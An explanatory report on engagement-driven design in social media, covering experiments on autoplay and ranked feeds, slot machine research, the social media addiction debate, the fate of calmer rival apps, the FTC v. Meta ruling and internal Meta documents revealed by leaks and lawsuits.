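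Before the experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Most also said they did not like content to continue automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, about a third planned to leave it off, and the rest were undecided. A sizable minority therefore preferred a setting they had never chosen, but the larger group still wanted the convenience of autoplay even after going without it. Netflix, which earns most of its money from subscriptions, may keep autoplay on by default for the customers who want it, or because people who watch more are less likely to cancel.

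Ranking is harder to judge because a feed has to have some order. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 American election. Meta's cooperation let them study more than 20,000 people on each platform for three months. People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the apps, so ranking does keep people on them longer.

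The chronological feed wasn't clearly better for users, though. It showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. It had no significant effect on polarization or political knowledge. Removing an engagement formula may not produce a healthier feed, because it also removes whatever the formula was doing well.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked people what they thought of the posts, rather than measuring what they did with each feed as Guess and colleagues did. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from the ranked and the chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users, mixed them, and asked each user, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

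Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets, and left readers feeling worse about the political side they opposed. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict these results if ranking had made the feed more moreish without making it much better.

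A feed built from what people say they want can show them less from the other political side. Milli and colleagues took each user's 20 or so tweets and kept the ten that the user rated highest. The resulting feed was happier and less hostile, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. With only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to include. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged the tweets in a survey, where people may be more high-minded than in their everyday browsing.

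### Sounds, near misses and speed on slot machines

Slot machine researchers can build a simulator and change one feature at a time, which nobody outside a social media company can easily do to a feed. Their best-known finding concerns what the psychologist Mike Dixon and colleagues named "losses disguised as wins", which are payouts smaller than the total bet on machines with many lines. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. She has lost five cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a real win.

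Dixon and colleagues measured the electrical conductance of players' skin, which rises slightly when excitement makes them sweat. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* reports that bigger wins produce bigger responses. In novices, disguised losses produced the same response as wins, and a larger one than ordinary losses. *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots* adds that people who bet on the maximum number of lines, as players tend to, meet more disguised losses than real wins, so a player who counts both as wins will think she wins more than twice as often as she does.

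Sound appears to cause at least part of the confusion. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, had people play a realistic simulator in which disguised losses came with either the usual cheerful sound or a negative one. Players usually wait a little longer before the next spin after a win than after a loss. With the negative sound, the pause after a disguised loss became more like the pause after an ordinary loss. The odds and payouts stayed the same, so a regulator could in principle correct the impression without changing them. The difference in pauses doesn't show whether people would then gamble less.

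A near miss is a losing spin that resembles a winning one, such as two cherries on the line and a third just above it. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, found that near misses excited, motivated and frustrated players more than other losses, and 10 of 11 studies linked them to large skin responses. But this excitement may not lead to more gambling. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2020) tested whether near misses kept pigeons and people responding after the wins had stopped, and found no such effect in either.

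Faster spins raise the hourly cost of play, so it matters whether players respond by stopping sooner. Harris and Griffiths (2018) reviewed the experiments on speed in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling on Psychological and Behavioural Factors* and found that players preferred faster games and thought them more exciting, but the results for how people gambled were less consistent. Laboratory volunteers often play with the experimenter's money for half an hour, so they probably don't behave exactly like people losing their own wages. Britain has since changed the speed of real machines, which provides a better test.

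### The dispute over addiction and harm

The DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, lists gambling disorder as an addiction but doesn't list social media addiction. Researchers disagree about whether social media addiction exists. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of Social Media Addiction Are Common but Costly*, found that 18% of a sample of American Instagram users considered themselves at least somewhat addicted, while only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. They think frequent use is usually habit, and that calling it addiction makes people feel less able to change it.

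The questions used to detect addiction can pick up a lot of ordinary behavior. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one sign of what the researchers classed as moderate addiction. The signs included checking the phone right after waking up, which over 70% did. Most participants thought their phones made their lives better, and 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

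Allcott and colleagues reply that economists can use the word "addictive" precisely without a diagnosis. They call a product addictive if it is habit-forming and people fail to cut back as they planned, and they measured both. This definition is reasonable but covers much milder problems than the ordinary word suggests. It includes a person who scrolls for 20 minutes longer than she planned as well as a person who has stopped sleeping, while courts and newspapers tend to mean the more severe cases.

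Measured harm is also small on average. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being among teenagers in large surveys. In the 2020 experiment, well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the group paid to cut down, mostly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

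Whether an effect of 0.09 is too small to matter depends on the comparison. Allcott and colleagues point out that it is 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy, which is respectable for three weeks of using an app less. An average can also hide a minority who are badly affected, as the wide spread in excess use suggests, or people who benefit, and it is hard to identify either group in a small study.

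The economists' dollar estimate is also modest. They calculate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of the total value of a single platform to Americans run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. So people can overuse an app and still be much better off with it than without it. But those totals ignore the harm to people who are left out, and counting it could change that conclusion.

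If people would choose in advance to switch a feature off, and the company leaves it on because it raises use, they lose time they would rather have kept. That is a case for changing the design, whether or not the use is called an addiction or has a large effect on depression. The evidence for this loss is fairly good, and much stronger than the evidence that social media makes the average adult ill, so basing the case on illness is an unnecessary risk.

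### What a few weeks with volunteers leave out

These experiments included almost no teenagers, even though the public argument centers on them. Participants in the 2020 study had an average age of 34, and none were under 18. The results were similar for those under 30. Adolescents might form habits more easily and know less about their own weaknesses, or they might get more out of seeing their friends online, but we can't tell which from an experiment on adults.

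Switching a feature off may also fail to reveal what it did when it was on. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and shifted about 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions on policy and current events. Users who moved the other way did not shift back.

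A likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect, since its participants had already spent years with ranked feeds. If habits persist in the same way, experiments that remove a feature for a few weeks would understate how much it had changed people, and removing it would help new users more than existing ones.

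Experiments on individuals also miss the effects of changing a platform for everyone. When one person gets a chronological feed, others keep writing posts for the ranked feed that everybody else sees. If a platform changed the feed for all its users, people would adapt their posts, and a person who cut down would find her friends online less often too. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin avoided this problem by comparing American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. But Facebook in the mid-2000s had neither autoplaying video nor a feed ranked by trained models.

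Infinite scroll is the best-known design, but few experiments of this kind have tested it. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) followed 72 people for a week. After 15 minutes of uninterrupted scrolling, it showed them a reminder that they could dismiss with a tap. *Can't Stop* (2026) followed 104 people for a week and also tried gentler interruptions, gradually covering the screen or making the phone vibrate. Both studies added friction to a feed that still had no end. The platforms could give a million people a feed that stops and see how they feel about it a year later, but outside researchers can't. Allcott and colleagues want the platforms to open their data to independent researchers, through partnerships or because the law requires it.

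## The market record of less engagement-driven social apps

People who want a calmer social app have been able to choose one for most of the past 15 years. If many users dislike engagement-maximizing design and can leave it, at least one of these apps should have taken a lasting share of users from the big platforms. The table lists seven of the best known. Each dropped or weakened some of the usual engagement features, though none dropped them all.

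| App | Launch | What was gentler | Reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 2010 | At most 50 friends, at first | About 15 million users | Sold in 2015, closed in 2018 |
| Ello | 2014 | No ads | About 1 million members within months | Turned into a site for artists, closed in 2023 |
| Vero | 2015 | No ads, newest posts first | About 3 million users in 2018 | Stayed small |
| Mastodon | 2016 | No ads, newest posts first | About 2.5 million monthly users in late 2022 | Lost many of them within months, survives on donations |
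| BeReal | 2020 | One prompt a day | 53 million installs by October 2022 | Sold in 2024, now carries ads |
| Cohost | 2022 | No ads, no public like counts | Tens of thousands of active users | Closed to new posts in October 2024 |
| Bluesky | 2023 | No ads, users choose how the feed is ordered | 15 million monthly users at its peak | Under 5 million by early 2026 |

None of these apps became a large, lasting rival. They ran into different problems, only some of which came from their gentler design.

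### Missing friends and missing money

Dave Morin, a former Facebook manager, built Path for sharing with close friends and raised more than $50 million for it. Path limited each user to 50 friends, which made the app calmer but slowed its spread, and new users found only the friends who had already joined. It did well in Indonesia, where enough people joined that users could find their friends, but it faded in the United States. This suggests that network effects contributed more to its decline there than its design did. Path also hurt itself by mishandling personal data. In 2012 users learned that it had copied their phones' address books without asking, and in 2013 it paid $800,000 to settle US charges over children's data.

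Mastodon was harder to use. Its monthly users rose to about 2.5 million after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, then fell to about 1.4 million by the end of January 2023. Newcomers had to pick one of thousands of independently run servers before they could join. The Irish Times (2024) described it as "off-puttingly techy for many" and reported that people leaving X tended to choose Bluesky or Meta's Threads. Threads let people sign up with their Instagram account and follow the same people, and 100 million people signed up within five days of its launch in July 2023. It opened with a ranked feed, so people who left X for Threads were still using a product designed to maximize engagement. Most of them seem to have cared more about finding others easily than about how the feed was ordered.

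Ello, Vero and Cohost never found a good source of revenue. Ello put a promise not to sell ads in its company charter and hoped to sell small optional features instead. Vero planned to charge a subscription but kept the app free when sign-ups surged in 2018, which its wealthy founder could afford. Cohost sold a $5 monthly subscription, but too few people bought it. When the site closed, its staff blamed a lack of funding and their own exhaustion.

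Advertising would not have solved this, because people spend less time on a calm app and so see fewer ads. If two apps show the same number of ads per minute at the same price per ad, the one people use for three minutes a day earns a twentieth as much per user as the one they use for an hour.

### BeReal and the daily photo

BeReal had many users and about $90 million from investors, so it is a better test of a limited design. Once a day, at an unpredictable time, the app prompts everyone to take a photo within two minutes, using both the front and back cameras. Users can't see their friends' photos until they have posted their own, and after that there is little to do until the next day.

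Cruz (2022), in *Tá crescendo?*, reported that BeReal had reached 53 million installs but that few people used it every day. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that 9% of its Android users opened it daily, compared with 39% for Instagram. Time spent would be an unfair measure of BeReal because it was designed for short visits, but most users weren't making even the one visit a day that it prompted them to make. Another firm, Apptopia, estimated that daily users fell from about 15 million in October 2022 to under 6 million the following March. BeReal disputed this and said it had 20 million.

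The big platforms copied BeReal quickly. Instagram added a two-camera mode and tested a daily prompt, and TikTok released a near-replica called TikTok Now in September 2022. The copies probably didn't cause BeReal's decline. TikTok shut its version down in June 2023, though it should have thrived if people had left BeReal for it. More likely, many users got bored of photographing the same everyday scenes.

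BeReal responded by giving people more to do. From 2023, anyone who posted on time could post again that day. In June 2024 the French games company Voodoo bought the app for €500 million and then built an advertising business on it. BeReal's investors made a good return, so a calm app can be worth a lot of money, but part of its value was an audience the next owner could show ads to.

### Bluesky

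Bluesky began in 2019 as a project inside Twitter. It still has an endless feed, but users can choose from many algorithms for ordering it, or write their own. bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*, a live tracker, counted 48.0 million accounts on December 2, 2026, with about 630,000 added in the previous 30 days.

Most of those accounts are idle. bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026) found that 1.1 million accounts, about 2% of the total, were active on October 24, and 456,526 of them posted. The count may miss people who only read. A forum post, *Bluesky falls below 5 million monthly active users, marking a 67% decline*, reports that monthly users fell from 15.12 million over roughly a year.

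Retention is poor, but it is unclear how much the design contributes to this. Bluesky's largest waves of new users came when people were angry with X, for example after the American election of 2024. People who joined to protest against X's owner weren't necessarily looking for a calmer feed, and they may not have found one, since more than half of the trending topics that bskycheck recorded on October 24 were political.

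Bluesky also has no main source of income. It has raised $123 million and employs about 50 people, according to Nighthaven's blog post *Atmosphere の経済* (2026). In 2025 it made more in one day from a T-shirt mocking Mark Zuckerberg than it had in two years of selling web domains. It proposed an $8 monthly plan in December 2024 but had not launched it by September 2026. Toni Schneider, who became its permanent chief executive in July, said in Fichter and Seemann's *Interview with Swiss-born Toni Schneider, CEO of Bluesky* (2026) that advertising would not be the company's main business. Bluesky plans to offer payment tools instead, EconoTimes reports in *Bluesky Plans Network-Wide Payment Tools as It Seeks Revenue Beyond Ads* (2026).

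Nighthaven argues that Bluesky would find it hard to charge for its app because its network is open. Anyone can build another app that shows the same posts, so a user who doesn't want to pay can switch without losing her friends. Bluesky has removed much of what traps people on other platforms, which also makes it harder for the company to earn money from its users. Its refusal to run ads is only a policy, and Nighthaven argues that investors who want their money back could reverse it.

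### The rival that won

TikTok reached the United States in 2018, and by early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it every month, so people do move to new apps. Much of the best evidence on how this happened comes from an antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, sued Meta in 2020, arguing that it had a monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the claim in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (November 2025). He had to decide whether TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta's apps, so his ruling describes many internal experiments that outsiders rarely see.

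TikTok is a poor comparison for Path or BeReal, because it had other advantages that make it hard to tell how much of its greater success came from a more engaging feed. New users didn't need friends on the app, which they did on Path and BeReal, because TikTok's main feed picks videos by predicting what will interest the viewer, whoever posted them. Users spend more than 70% of their time in that feed. TikTok also had a rich parent, the Chinese company ByteDance, which merged it with Musical.ly, an app with about 100 million users, and reportedly spent nearly $1 billion advertising TikTok in 2018.

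Much of the time people spent on TikTok came from Meta's apps. In 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17% to 26% less because of it. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. An economist hired by Meta compared this with a weighted average of other countries chosen to match India's earlier usage. In that average, Facebook use hadn't changed and Instagram use had risen only about 25%. When TikTok went offline in the United States for half a day in January 2025, teenagers there doubled their time on Instagram.

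Meta responded by copying TikTok. It added Reels, a feed of short videos from strangers, to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021, while YouTube launched Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three products were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024, even though Reels carried fewer ads than the older feeds and reduced Meta's revenue in the short term.

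By January 2025, looking at content from friends accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Over the previous two years, that share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram, where the share of time spent on Reels had more than tripled.

### Whether users wanted the change

The FTC argued that Meta had made its apps worse by neglecting friends' posts, even though users said in surveys that they wanted more of them. Boasberg gave more weight to users' behavior. Facebook had raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some users' feeds and lowered it by 20% in others, and time spent barely changed in either group. When Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to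 stop using it. Boasberg thought this looked like a company "giving its customers what they want".

The extra time alone proves little, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions lengthen both when content is better and when it is harder to stop watching. The other two results are better evidence for Boasberg's view. If Reels had only made Instagram harder to stop using, users who understood this should have opened it less, but they opened it more. However, a stronger habit would also bring people back more often, and the average visit grew by about a third. Some of the gain may also have come from people watching on Instagram what they would otherwise have watched on TikTok. The campus experiment on TikTok also showed that people can keep using an app that they would pay to have everyone give up.

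The test of friends' posts was also mild. It changed the mix of posts in a feed that still had no end, so it can't show how people would feel about a feed that showed their friends' news and then stopped. Friends-only sections inside the big apps haven't done well so far. TikTok users, for example, spend about 1% of their time in the app's friends-only tab. But they have to choose that tab over the main feed every time, which someone with a self-control problem would struggle to do.

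User discontent also had little measurable effect on Meta's business. The company's surveys showed a long decline in how people felt about it, with the sharpest fall after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. One internal study found no significant and consistent effect of this sentiment on posting, commenting, liking or advertising revenue. Boasberg concluded that the surveys mostly reflected news coverage rather than the quality of the apps. Even so, the study's results gave Meta little commercial reason to fear bad press.

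The ruling fits Ichihashi and Kim's theory that apps competing for the same hours make each other more addictive. Meta's executives testified that nearly all Americans already have the main apps, so companies compete for their spare time. Boasberg used time spent as his best measure of market share and put Meta's share at about 30%. Competition pushed Meta to replace friends' posts with a more engaging feed of strangers' videos. The ruling addressed only whether Meta had a monopoly, so it doesn't establish whether competition increased Americans' total time on these apps or mostly moved it between them. How much harm competition did depends partly on which happened.

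The FTC said in January 2026 that it would appeal Meta's win in the antitrust case (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026), and it was still pursuing the appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). A reversal could change Meta's legal position, but not the fact that TikTok drew users' time and Meta copied it.

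### Calmer products that lasted

The most successful calm alternative to the social feed is probably the group chat. By 2018, people sent 63 messages on Facebook for every post they made. A group chat usually has no ranking formula, and it has nothing new to read once everyone stops talking. Many people who wanted news from their friends therefore moved from the feed to chats, often ones run by the same company.

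Losing users didn't make Instagram's feed calmer. An internal Instagram presentation warned that the app was "running out of" friends' posts to show, and Meta filled the gap with videos from strangers. This resembles Hirschman's worry that the most demanding customers leave first, although cheaper mobile data and better recommendation software were pushing feeds toward video anyway.

Other calm products have lasted by doing one limited job, without needing to keep users online for long. Front Porch Forum has run neighborhood forums in the US state of Vermont since 2006. Its staff read posts before publishing them and send most members a single daily newsletter, and local advertisers and donors cover the costs. It has more than 200,000 members in a state of about 650,000 people, so a newcomer's neighbors are probably there already. Wikipedia has no ads and lives on donations. Wordle offers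 one word puzzle a day, and The New York Times, which bought it in 2022, can use it to attract subscribers.

A product that charges users can still be designed to keep them using it. Netflix without ads costs American subscribers $17.99 a month and still plays the next episode automatically. Few people pay for social media when a free version is available. European regulators require Meta to offer ad-free versions of its apps, at €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 on phones, and the District Court found that fewer than one user in 10,000 had signed up. But these versions remove only the ads, so low demand for them isn't evidence of low demand for a feed that ends. Ads may even reduce use a little, because Facebook users who saw none in an experiment spent 7% more time on the app.

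### Which apps get counted

Most new social apps fail, whatever their design. Google+ closed to consumers in 2019 despite the backing of one of the world's richest companies. Vine, which offered an endless feed of six-second videos years before TikTok, closed in 2017. Nobody can tell whether less engagement-driven apps fail more often than engagement-driven ones, because there is no full list of both that includes the many apps that closed before anyone wrote about them.

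Well-known cases also give a skewed picture, because apps usually become well known through a sudden surge. A surge brings in curious people who were never likely to stay, so a steep fall afterwards is normal. Small apps that last without a surge get little attention. Buddies, a French app that hides the day's photos until 6 p.m., was still available in July 2026 with 4,441 ratings in Google's app store, according to Gizmodo's *Buddies* (2026). Those facts don't show whether it is a failure or a good small business.

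An app can also succeed with a less engagement-driven design and later abandon it, and then nobody counts it as a success for that design. In 2010 Instagram was a feed of photos from accounts the user had chosen to follow, and it was growing fast in that form when Facebook bought it in 2012. Americans now spend most of their time on Instagram watching Reels.

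## Company documents and what platforms changed after exposure

Bad press had little measurable effect on Meta's revenue, but exposure might still change a product, because managers may agree with the critics or want to prevent a law. Social media companies have faced three waves of exposure since 2017. Former insiders criticized the designs in public, then Facebook product manager Frances Haugen leaked thousands of pages of internal research in 2021, and lawsuits have since revealed many more documents. The table scores the main changes that followed on the five-step scale.

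| Year | Change | Where it applied | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Facebook showed fewer viral videos | Main feed | Changed default, later undone |
| 2018 | Facebook ranked posts by expected interactions | Main feed | No change, since one measure of engagement replaced another |
| 2018 | Screen-time dashboards | Added tool | Optional tool |
| 2021 | Users could hide like counts | Added tool | Optional tool |
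| 2021 | Facebook gave predicted comments and shares less weight on political posts | Main feed | Changed default, reversed from 2025 |
| 2021 | Instagram's Take a Break reminder | Added tool | Optional tool |
| 2023 | TikTok's 60-minute prompt for teenagers | Added tool | Changed default, with almost no effect |
| 2024 | Instagram muted teenagers' notifications at night | Notifications | Changed default |
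| 2024 | Instagram told teenagers to leave after 60 minutes | Added tool | Disclosure, since the feed carries on |

### The slogan Facebook borrowed

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, started a campaign called Time Well Spent. He argued that companies should judge a product by whether people were glad of the time they spent on it, rather than by how much time they spent. In November 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said that features such as likes worked by "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology", and that the people who built them understood this and did it anyway.

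Facebook was changing its feed at about the same time. Facebook (2018) reported in its results for the last quarter of 2017 that it had begun showing fewer viral videos "to make sure people's time is well spent", and that its changes had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. WGBH (2018) put the fall at roughly 5%.

This is probably the best evidence that critics can change a feed. The company accepted a measurable drop in use, though no law required it to, and explained the decision in Harris's words. But it gave up little. Revenue was 47% higher than a year earlier, and daily users rose worldwide, although Computerworld reported a drop from 185 million to 184 million in the United States and Canada. Competition later undid the change. In 2021, with TikTok taking its users' time, Facebook added Reels and filled the feed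 with strangers' videos again.

### What the new ranking rewarded

Zuckerberg announced a better-known change in January 2018, too late to account for those 50 million hours. He told his product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, Fortune (2018) reported. The feed would rank friends' posts higher and publishers' posts lower. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but that the time would be more valuable.

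Facebook also had a more self-interested reason. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from the documents Haugen leaked that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site, and one employee said in a training video that people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". The fear of losing users did influence Facebook, but its data scientists never worked out why people were interacting less, and the company set out to raise interactions directly.

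Facebook scored posts with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected. Before that adjustment, a post with 100 likes and no comments earned 100 points, while a post with 10 likes and 10 significant comments earned 310, whether the comments were congratulations or insults.

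Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn about the kind of posts this rewarded. His example, a BuzzFeed list of 21 things that white people supposedly say, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the post or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted all the comments as significant, they carried as much weight as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did much worse. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

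Facebook's own data scientists agreed that the ranking had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. When they surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. But the change was working by the company's main measures. In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of people using the site each day had mostly improved. A rise in visits would normally suggest that people value an app more, which conflicts with what many users said in the survey.

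The staff proposed several fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the software predicted people would keep commenting on and resharing as the posts passed from stranger to stranger. Facebook did this for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests suggested that it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that he was open to a test, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with the interaction score.

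In August 2021, shortly before the leaked documents appeared, Facebook said it was gradually giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The announcement followed user surveys and criticism of how people had used Facebook to organize the attack on the US Capitol. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would start bringing political content back.

Facebook argued that people will exploit any ranking formula, and that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the company existed. The second point is fair. The memos are good evidence that the ranking rewarded publishers and parties for starting arguments, but they can't show how much angrier it made the public.

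### Dashboards and hidden likes

The companies' other response to the insiders was to let people track their own use. Google and Apple announced screen-time tools for phones in May and June 2018, and Facebook and Instagram followed in August with dashboards that showed users their average daily time and let them set a reminder. Two Apple shareholders, the investment firm Jana Partners and California's teachers' pension fund, had asked Apple that January to do more about children's phone use. Apple could agree without giving up much revenue because it makes most of its money from selling devices. Facebook's reminder also put little revenue at risk, because people could dismiss it and keep scrolling.

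In 2019 Instagram began testing hidden like counts in Canada, then extended the test to several other countries, including the United States. Users could still see who had liked their own posts, but other people no longer saw a total. In May 2021 Instagram ended the test, restored the counts for everyone and added an option to hide them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that some people had liked the change and others hadn't.

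The Wall Street Journal later reported, from Haugen's documents, that the tests of hiding likes had found no change in overall measures of well-being. Executives still expected the press and parents to see a launch as a sign that the company cared. If hiding likes did nothing for people, Instagram was right to make it optional, and some outside supporters were too enthusiastic about it. Public complaints can also fail as a corrective more generally, because a company that responds to them will tend to fix whatever people complain about, which may not be what is hurting them.

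The option to hide like counts was also clumsy to use. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), published by the American children's advocacy group Fairplay, found that teenagers had to publish each post before they could hide its likes in that post's settings, and could not hide likes on all their posts at once. Instagram had also quietly withdrawn the option to hide view counts. Meta agreed to hide like counts from American teenagers by default only in a legal settlement in August 2026, seven years after the first test.

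### The Haugen disclosures

Haugen gave her documents to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US securities regulator, and testified to the Senate in October 2021. The finding that got the most attention, from a 2020 slide, was that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that body image was the exception among the 12 problems the research covered, and that on the other 11, girls who struggled were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Both findings are based on teenagers' own opinions about what affected them, so neither can establish what effect Instagram had.

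Other documents dealt more directly with compulsive use. Facebook's researchers had estimated from surveys that about one user in eight used the site in a way that harmed their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. The Journal reported that a well-being team had suggested fixes, and that Facebook had adopted some, including optional features for taking breaks, before closing the team in 2019. One in eight was hundreds of millions of people, and Facebook knew the estimate when it chose optional tools. The researchers didn't claim that Facebook alone had caused these users' problems, and the company objected to calling them addiction.

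Facebook responded quickly where it had least to lose. In September 2021, three days before a Senate hearing on the leaked research, it paused Instagram Kids, a planned version for children under 13. The pause may have spared many children an engagement-driven app, but it changed nothing for existing users, so it can't be rated on the scale. Critics also weren't the only source of pressure, since 44 attorneys general had already asked the company to drop the plan. That December, the day before Mosseri testified to the Senate, Instagram launched Take a Break, a reminder that users could switch on.

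Users and advertisers mostly stayed. The share price fell about 5% the day after Haugen first appeared on television, but Facebook's apps were also offline for about six hours that day. The shares fell much more, by 26%, in February 2022, when the company (by then renamed Meta) reported a drop in Facebook's daily users. Meta blamed competition from TikTok and warned that Apple's new privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion in advertising that year. The shares kept falling until November 2022 but reached a new record high by January 2024.

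Meta's revenue was $86 billion in 2020, the year before the leak. It rose to $118 billion in 2021, dipped to $117 billion in 2022 and grew again in 2023. California's attorney general put the 2025 figure at $200 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). Nobody can say how much faster Meta would have grown without the leak. But the one serious setback came from Apple and TikTok, and it gave Meta a reason to make its feed more like TikTok's.

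### Targets for time spent

Lawsuits have also forced companies to hand over documents that no employee chose to leak. Many of the Meta documents concern whether it tried to increase the time people spent on its platforms. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg gave a goal of raising time spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a 2016 email that named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal. Lawyers also showed jurors goals for increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which doesn't allow users under 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

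Zuckerberg accepts that time spent was once a major goal. In a deposition reported by Fortune (2026), he said the company had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. The plaintiffs' lawyers responded by citing later "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable.

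A milestone could be a forecast rather than a target, so this document doesn't prove that Zuckerberg misled anyone. Instagram's engineers now judge most changes to the feed by the number of sessions, which fits his account. But a formula that maximizes visits still maximizes engagement, so whether he misled anyone may not matter much.

### A reminder that few teenagers used

The best-documented decision in the recent trials concerns Take a Break, Instagram's reminder feature. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that an internal document put the share of teenagers using it at 1.8% at one point. Mosseri had told the public that more than 90% of the people who used it kept it on. Both figures can be true, because if 20 teenagers in 1,000 switch on the reminder and 18 keep it on, 90% have kept it and 1.8% are using it. Mosseri agreed in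 court that Meta had never disclosed the lower figure, so parents could not have known it.

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the team wanted to turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers but didn't get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how long and how often people used the app. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, adds that he left soon afterwards. This is one former employee's recollection, but it closely resembles what Stepanov wrote in 2020 about a different product.

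Mosseri said the low uptake became "entirely moot" in late 2024, when Instagram made the reminder the default for teenagers. A lawyer for the states pointed out that they had sued in 2023. Congress was also considering a child safety bill, and the press had criticized Meta for years, so the timing doesn't show how much the lawsuit contributed. But Meta had left the reminder optional through nearly two years of bad publicity before the states sued.

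Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and a contractor there from 2019 to 2021, attributed the company's choices to its incentives. He testified that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* that he also called the Take a Break feature "designed to fail", because teenagers had to find it and could then dismiss it with a tap. He compared it to an airbag that the driver has to switch on before every trip.

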